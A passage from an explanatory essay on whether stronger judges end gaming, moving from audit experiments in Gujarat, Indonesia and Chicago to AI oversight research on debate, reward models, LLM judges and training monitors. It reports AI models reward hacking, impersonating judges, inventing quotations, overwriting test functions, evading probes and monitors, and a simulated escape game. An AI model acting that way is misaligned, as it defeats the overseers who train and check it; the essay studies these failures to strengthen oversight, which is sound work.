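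Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, checked these reports by sending engineers to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a few weeks. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

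The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

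Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The changes cut such false reports by about 80% without giving auditors better equipment or a new way to spot pollution. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were much less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, which changed who paid them.

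False reporting continued under the new system. 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of plants.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Water pollution fell most clearly, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty control plants contribute a lot to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

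Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which stayed above the limit but by less, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. Honest reports would have had much less effect if the regulator had ignored them.

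The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Some of the changes probably need each other. Random assignment is little use if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and so is a high fee if nobody checks them. The average pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the bonus began, while reports from the control plants barely changed. This is some evidence of the bonus's effect, but a comparison over time is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

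Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, which took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so officials have no say in the choice. But the 80% figure comes from the two-year trial, and plants and auditors have longer to arrange side payments in a permanent system.

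### Missing money on village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested a simpler change, making an audit certain. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. Officials could steal by billing for rocks they never bought or for work that villagers had done for free. To measure the theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated the materials and labour used, and compared their cost with the village's reported spending. They also built short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel normally disappears during construction.

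A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told a random group of villages, before they started building, that auditors would definitely come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In those villages, 19.2% of the road money was missing, compared with 27.7% in the others. Other ways of analysing the data give somewhat different figures, and Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30% of the missing money. The exact levels depend on the estimates of normal losses, but these affect the difference between the groups much less.

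The threat of an audit seems to have reduced theft. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and theft fell about as much in villages that auditors had not yet visited as in villages they had already visited.

Almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Even in villages that did not expect an audit, officials reported prices for materials that closely matched the real ones. Like Danish taxpayers, they were honest about the figure that somebody else could easily check. Anyone can ask a supplier the price of gravel, but measuring how much of it is under a road requires digging.

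*Displacement* showed up in hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not whether workers were related to the people in charge. Relatives of the project's head had an advantage in getting paid work on the road that was about 14 percentage points larger in audited villages than elsewhere, and for relatives of village officials the advantage was about eight points larger. These are big differences, since only 30% of surveyed households had someone in a paid job on the road. Officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the work well. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive.

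A fifth of the money disappeared even when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors could detect signs of theft, since villages with worse paperwork scores also had more money missing. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were lapses in procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which look suspicious but don't prove a crime. Village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money was missing in those villages.

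Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, the researchers sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others they included anonymous comment forms with the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the two measures reduced missing money by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Invitations alone reduced theft from the wage budget by 14 to 22 points. Workers had a personal reason to ask what had happened to their pay, whereas the benefit of catching someone who had skimped on rocks would be spread across the whole village. Materials cost far more than labour, so the overall effect was small.

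### A detector for altered school tests

None of these experiments improved the judge's judgement. The best-known case that did is an algorithm for catching teachers who cheat on their pupils' tests. In the 1990s, American schools attached growing rewards and punishments to test scores. In California, teachers at schools with large gains could earn bonuses of up to $25,000, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* Some teachers responded by changing pupils' answers or giving pupils the correct ones. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

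Their algorithm looks for classes where scores jump in one year and then fall back, and where the answers also form an unlikely pattern, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. A good teacher may produce a jump in scores, but the gain should last and shouldn't come with copied strings of answers.

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited the researchers to try the algorithm on new results. The schools retested 117 classrooms under close supervision, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell sharply in the classes the algorithm had flagged as likely cheats. Classes that had made large gains without arousing suspicion kept their gains, as did randomly chosen classes.

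This is an impressive test of a detector, because the algorithm made its predictions before the retest and the classes with honest gains show that it wasn't just flagging successful teachers. But the retest measured whether the algorithm could find cheating, not whether teachers cheated less afterwards. Measuring that would require comparing later cheating in schools that used the algorithm with cheating in schools that did not. Teachers who learned how it worked might also alter answers less conspicuously, for instance by changing different questions for different pupils.

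Somebody in charge also has to want to use the detector. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* argues that in large cheating scandals the decision to break the rules tends to come from school and district leaders, who organise teachers to take part. Such leaders are unlikely to invite researchers to look for cheating, so the detector may be least used where cheating is worst.

### What did the work

| Case | New evidence from outside | New incentives for the judge | Sharper judgement | Effect on cheating |
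|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish wages and interest | Reports by employers and banks | No | No | Evasion close to zero |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Surprise re-inspections | Yes | No | False reports down about 80% |
| Indonesian road audits | A certain audit instead of an unlikely one | No | No | Missing money down about 30% |
| Chicago's school tests | Supervised retests | No | Yes | Later cheating not measured |

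Independent information has the most consistent record of stopping manipulation. In theory, one condition for gaming to stop is that even the smallest fake takes substantial effort or money, and independent information comes closest to meeting it. A Danish employee who wants to hide a single day's wages has to persuade an employer to falsify a report. Chip cards similarly make even a single counterfeit hard to produce.

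A later trial in Gujarat helps to separate the effect of information from the effect of incentives. In Surat, 344 factories already had devices that sent live readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in which plants need permits to pollute and can sell the ones they don't use. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30% compared with the others. Both groups were monitored continuously, so the difference came from making plants pay for each unit of pollution. The market still needed accurate readings to work.

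None of the experiments changed penalties alone. The effect was stronger on village heads who faced an election, which suggests that penalties matter, but those villages may have differed in other ways. The pressure on banks that handled spammers' payments also suggests this, since it worked by taking away the profit.

A defender of the original prediction could fairly argue that a judge with better information is a more capable judge, which would make the Danish case a real success for the prediction. But acting on the prediction would then mean giving judges better information rather than making them cleverer. With a cleverer program to read the same unsupported declarations, the Danish tax office could have looked for odd patterns, but it still wouldn't have known what anyone earned. In Gujarat, better judgement would not have helped, because the auditors who reported false readings were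 already able to take true ones.

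## What do plans for overseeing stronger AI expect of better judges?

An AI system's work can be much harder to check than an auditor's work in Gujarat, where inspectors could repeat the readings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists things that people struggle to evaluate, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the delayed effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem.

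Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The score often comes from human raters or from a reward model trained to predict their ratings. Raters don't need to be able to do a task themselves to judge it. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. But if raters can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good to them, and a more capable model may only get better at producing such work.

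### Helpers for the judge

Leike and colleagues, then mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistant then helps people judge a more capable system, which helps them judge the next one. For example, a person training a system to write novels might use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar, instead of reading every draft.

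To keep people from being fooled, the plan gives each assistant a simpler job than the system it helps to judge, so that the assistant's own work is easier to check. This relies on evaluation being easier than production for most tasks, and on people checking everything that matters, because a system may do anything with a part nobody evaluates. Leike and colleagues suggested having one assistant propose what to check and another look for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by early assistants would grow into larger ones later.

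A simpler form of help is a *model-written critique*, in which a model lists the flaws in an answer and a person checks them. This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems. In one of those studies, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

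Weak-to-strong training instead uses labels from a weaker model to train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that the student could outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a student with 60% accuracy learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. The hope is that the student already knows much of what it needs and can learn from the labels which task to do without picking up all the teacher's mistakes. The method does not make the teacher harder to fool, and a student that copied the mistakes would match its training labels better than one that did not.

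### How debate is supposed to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

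Their example about prime numbers shows how a judge might settle a question that is too big to check directly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. She must also say how many are in the first half, which fixes her figure for the second. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

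Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of debate, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program, could see only six pixels of each image. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the players could not fake a pixel, so the judge's evidence was as reliable as an employer's report to the Danish tax office. A judge would not have that guarantee in a debate held in ordinary language.

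### What the proponents predicted

In their 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues come closest to predicting that better judges will end gaming. They describe reward gaming, in which a system exploits errors in its reward model, as "in principle solvable by improving the reward model". They also write that a class of problems, including systems that cheat when nobody is watching, "should disappear" if people supply the right data and the reward model generalises correctly.

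Leike and colleagues hedged their forecast and gave no date for it. They said that whether reward gaming could be overcome in practice was one of the biggest open questions, and that their plan might not succeed. They also excluded reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its score. A more accurate judge doesn't prevent tampering, so they suggested securing the software and hardware instead.

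Irving and colleagues argued from their proof that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice. They didn't know whether people are above that threshold, and worried that judges might favour what they already believed.

Some recent proponents expect less of the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think debate is more likely than other methods to keep working as models improve, because the model being trained also helps the judge. In effect, they hope the judge will keep pace, which doesn't imply that models will stop looking for weaknesses. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) expects oversight of very capable systems to depend less on "the judge's raw scrutiny" than on rules that reward finding the truth. In its method, AI advisers work together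 to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check.

### Does debate help judges?

Early tests in 2022 found that short debates did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about a long text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by having two language models argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

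Part of that gain probably came from the judge learning what was in the text. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where they could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on these tasks.

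Many of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That rule may make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, since a model free to choose would often defend the right answer.

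Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. In their experiment, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles and five pairs of models. For three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 with the main instructions, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, it made no measurable difference.

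Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single critique would have worked about as well as a debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. In it, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They were chosen so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

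| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time on two-answer questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The people in the debate group also started with more errors than those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but results from AI judges were mixed overall, which is a problem for any plan in which AI judges replace people.

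### Training with debate

These tests gave judges finished debates, but a model in training can make thousands of attempts and learn what fools its judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In their main experiment, they used an answer key only to measure the results and to train a separate model for comparison.

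When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to reward hack, raising its scores while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them later.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the score the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for the model trained on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Preserving the gain was more useful, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

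The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge mistook for strong argument. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150. When they made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, although letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. A length limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Mathematics has clear answers, so debate may work less well on questions where even experts disagree.

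### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating at a task is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

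An overseer with an equal rating succeeds half the time. One rated 400 points lower succeeds about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points lower succeeds 1% of the time.

These ratings are for a particular task, and general ability may affect the overseer's rating more than that of the model it oversees, or the reverse. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games: a debate judged by the overseer, a search for sabotage in a computer program, Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its company. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In the sabotage game, general ability hardly helped the overseer but helped the saboteur a lot, mainly by making it more likely to write sabotage that worked. A smarter judge may therefore keep up on some tasks and fall behind on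 others.

They also modelled oversight in stages, as in recursive reward modelling, where each system checks a slightly stronger one. Smaller gaps are easier to handle, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings. If the opponent is 800 points more capable, a single stage succeeds 9% of the time. With four stages, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time, the highest rate for any number of stages. If the gap doubles to 1,600 points, the highest rate is 11%, with eight stages.

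For the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages for each:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The other estimates keep falling as the gap widens, while the estimate for debate levels off near 50%.

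These are projections from single-stage games between models that researchers had told to deceive. They also assume that a failure at one stage doesn't affect the next, and they measure general ability by people's votes on chatbot answers. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems. More generally, a judge can improve and still fail more often if the systems it judges improve faster.

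### Arguments with hidden flaws

Debate has another problem even if both debaters are equally capable, because the original proof assumed they could do unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption, but its debaters must write out the complete argument, which gives up much of the benefit of focusing on one disputed point.

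When computation is limited, a liar can exploit *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. But to say which one, he would have to find the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, so Alice's lie is easier to tell than to refute. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out the problem in 2020.

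In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says that exactly one step is false, so the conclusion fails, and gives each step a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low for some step, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. So Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and Bob no longer has to find it.

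A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a sound argument. If all ten steps are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can still claim that one is false and give each step a 90% probability. Each estimate is only ten percentage points too low, but his verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong. The guarantee for honest arguments therefore requires *stability*: if each step has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρε*. A smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument. The ten-step chain has *ρ* = 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has *ρ* = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

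The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the claim about the drug and 1,000 for the chain. If Alice has only fragile arguments, the method rejects them even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which tend to be fragile.

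The guarantee also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim in her own argument and that training actually finds the strategies the theory describes. It holds on average over many questions, so individual debates can still end with the wrong verdict. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The corrected proof still treats the human's answer to the final small question as true, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.

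## Are stronger AI judges gamed less?

Besides helping a judge through debate, developers can use a stronger judge. If the original prediction holds for AI, a stronger judge should be harder to game. Researchers have tested this with reward models and with LLM judges, which are large language models asked to grade or compare outputs. Stronger judges did better in some tests, though rarely well enough to end the gaming, and worse in others.

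### Larger reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the first careful measurements in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked how the large model rated those answers.

One way to select answers is best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. As *n* grows, the chosen answers differ more and more from what the model usually writes. If *d* is the square root of this difference (measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the true reward follows

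*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly further selection undoes the gain. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to zero when *d* = 10. Halving *β* doubles the peak to 5 and moves it to *d* = 10. A developer can then select harder before the true reward starts to fall, but it still falls after the peak.

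These numbers are only for illustration, since even choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a *d* of about 3.2. In the experiments, *β* decreased by a roughly similar amount with each tenfold increase in the reward model's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger reward models could therefore withstand more selection. But the formula predicts an eventual fall for any *β* above zero, and it doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of the judge.

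### A proof about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect reward could ever be completely safe to optimise. They compared the true reward with a proxy, the reward that developers use in training. The two are *hackable* if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward.

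One example is a robot that can clean three rooms. Each room has a true value of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it can never raise its proxy score by doing worse overall, so the proxy is unhackable. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom half the time, has a true value and a proxy value of 1.5, so the proxy scores this second policy higher even though its true value is lower.

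The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means the robot can slightly adjust the probability of each action in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Looking only at policies that score well doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result by adding a technical condition, which excludes cases such as a list of only two policies.

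Under the theorem's conditions, making a reward model more accurate can't make it unhackable unless its ranking becomes perfect. But a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward count as hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens and how much a better judge reduces it.

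### Answers with nothing in them

During a training run in 2025, a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". An LLM judge kept marking these as correct, even though it had the right answer for comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) then tested ten near-empty responses, including a single colon and a blank space, on many judges. In the worst cases, judges accepted them more than 80% of the time. The table gives results for one set of questions on many subjects.

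| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA3, 8 billion | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA3, 70 billion | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In both the Qwen and LLaMA families, the larger judge was easier to fool. GPT-o1 and Claude 4 were much harder to fool, although GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another set of questions.

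Retraining worked better than making the judge larger. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Two judges trained on this data rejected nearly all the near-empty answers (in the worst case they accepted about 5%) and still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the added examples, so the judges had learned more than a list of phrases, but the test covered only this type of trick.

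In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of attack and found no consistent advantage for stronger judges or for those designed to reason. None of the eight defences they tested was best on all three of protection, ordinary accuracy and cost. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted most standard attacks, but the researchers got past it by combining two methods.

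### Wrong answers that look right

Judging is harder without an answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on those verdicts. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results. The model had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low.

Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to make more convincing mistakes, which also fooled judges not used in training.

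| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge was better than the one used in training, but it still accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers.

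A judge can overstate accuracy most on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. At worst, it accepts every wrong answer, so the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the model was allowed to reason and got 84% of answers right, the gap was only about 9 points.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's answer solved most of the problem. A judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but the same judge accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This worked because the judge could solve more than 90% of these problems itself. On programming problems, committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the pass rate from 38 points to 23, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter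 judge's from 59 to 64. The method is therefore less useful for scalable oversight, where the judge often can't do the task.

General ability doesn't guarantee that a judge can do a particular task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) ran a program that repeatedly generated solutions to small coding tasks and kept those that scored highest on a combination of visible tests and an LLM judge's verdict. On one task, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 and then 93 of 96 solutions scored highly but failed hidden tests. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 did. Opus cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked both models to do the task themselves, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three.

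Committing first reduced the number of faulty high scorers on that task to zero. On a second task, which neither model could solve, it raised their number from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75, because the search now favoured solutions that shared the judge's mistake. The study covered only four tasks, and two of them showed no gaming. But checking a judge's ability at a task in advance is cheap, and cost Gozel pennies.

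### Training under a monitor

Developers can also use a judge as a monitor that looks for cheating during training and penalises it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in detail in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests.

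The researchers left a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own. They didn't tell the model about this or prompt it to cheat. Without a monitor, it learned to exploit the loophole in all ten training runs.

They then added monitors that took points away from answers they flagged, and compared three types:

- An LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, read each answer. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole.
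- A probe, a small program trained on other examples of cheating, looked for signs of it in the model's internal activity.
- An idealised monitor started with the correct verdicts, which the researchers knew, and reversed some at random to give an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%.

A run counted as hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers nearly disappeared. After training, the researchers closed the loophole and measured how many problems the model could solve.

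With the idealised monitors, higher accuracy meant less hacking and better programming. The realistic monitors did worse than would be expected from this trend, and most runs with the basic probe or judge still ended in hacking. An idealised monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was 70% or higher.

The idealised monitor's mistakes were random, so the model couldn't learn which hacks would get through and could only respond to the average reward. A hack earned 3.5 points, and a 90% accurate monitor deducted 3 of them nine times out of ten, leaving 0.8 on average. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, given a 35% success rate and some wrongful penalties, so honesty earned more. With a 70% accurate monitor, a hack averages 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so accuracy matters even when a monitor's errors are random.

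A real judge's mistakes follow patterns, and the model learned some of them. Without a monitor, 5% of its hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 29% under the LLM judge. The share that printed labelled test cases, which made the code look properly tested, rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was only slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features, so no single feature explains its failure. Comments inside the code were more strongly linked to the judge's mistakes but did not become more common. An honest programmer might also add an explanation, just as an honest editor might shorten paragraphs that an AI search engine will read.

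The model first got past the probe by using hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later, the model's internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's score.

Wong and colleagues compared four LLM judges that were about equally accurate before training, and the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge could solve 19.4% of the test problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen3's accuracy but reduced GLM's.

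However, a stronger judge brought in after training was not much better at catching what the model had learned. In three of the runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

Light penalties didn't stop the hacking, and heavy ones increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest version, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced hacking because honest attempts succeeded more often. Even with no monitor, only 60% of runs on easy problems ended in hacking.

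Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model writing biographies could earn points by inventing facts. Combining a stronger judge, easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging answers cut the hacking rate by 23 percentage points in the first task and 86 in the second. Both results matched or nearly matched those of a model trained without the loophole.

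In the biography task, the basic judge had not helped, and the improvement depended on both the stronger judge and the lower threshold. This is some of the best evidence that better AI judges can contain gaming. But the researchers knew the loopholes and used a small model. They also concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

### How often frontier models hack

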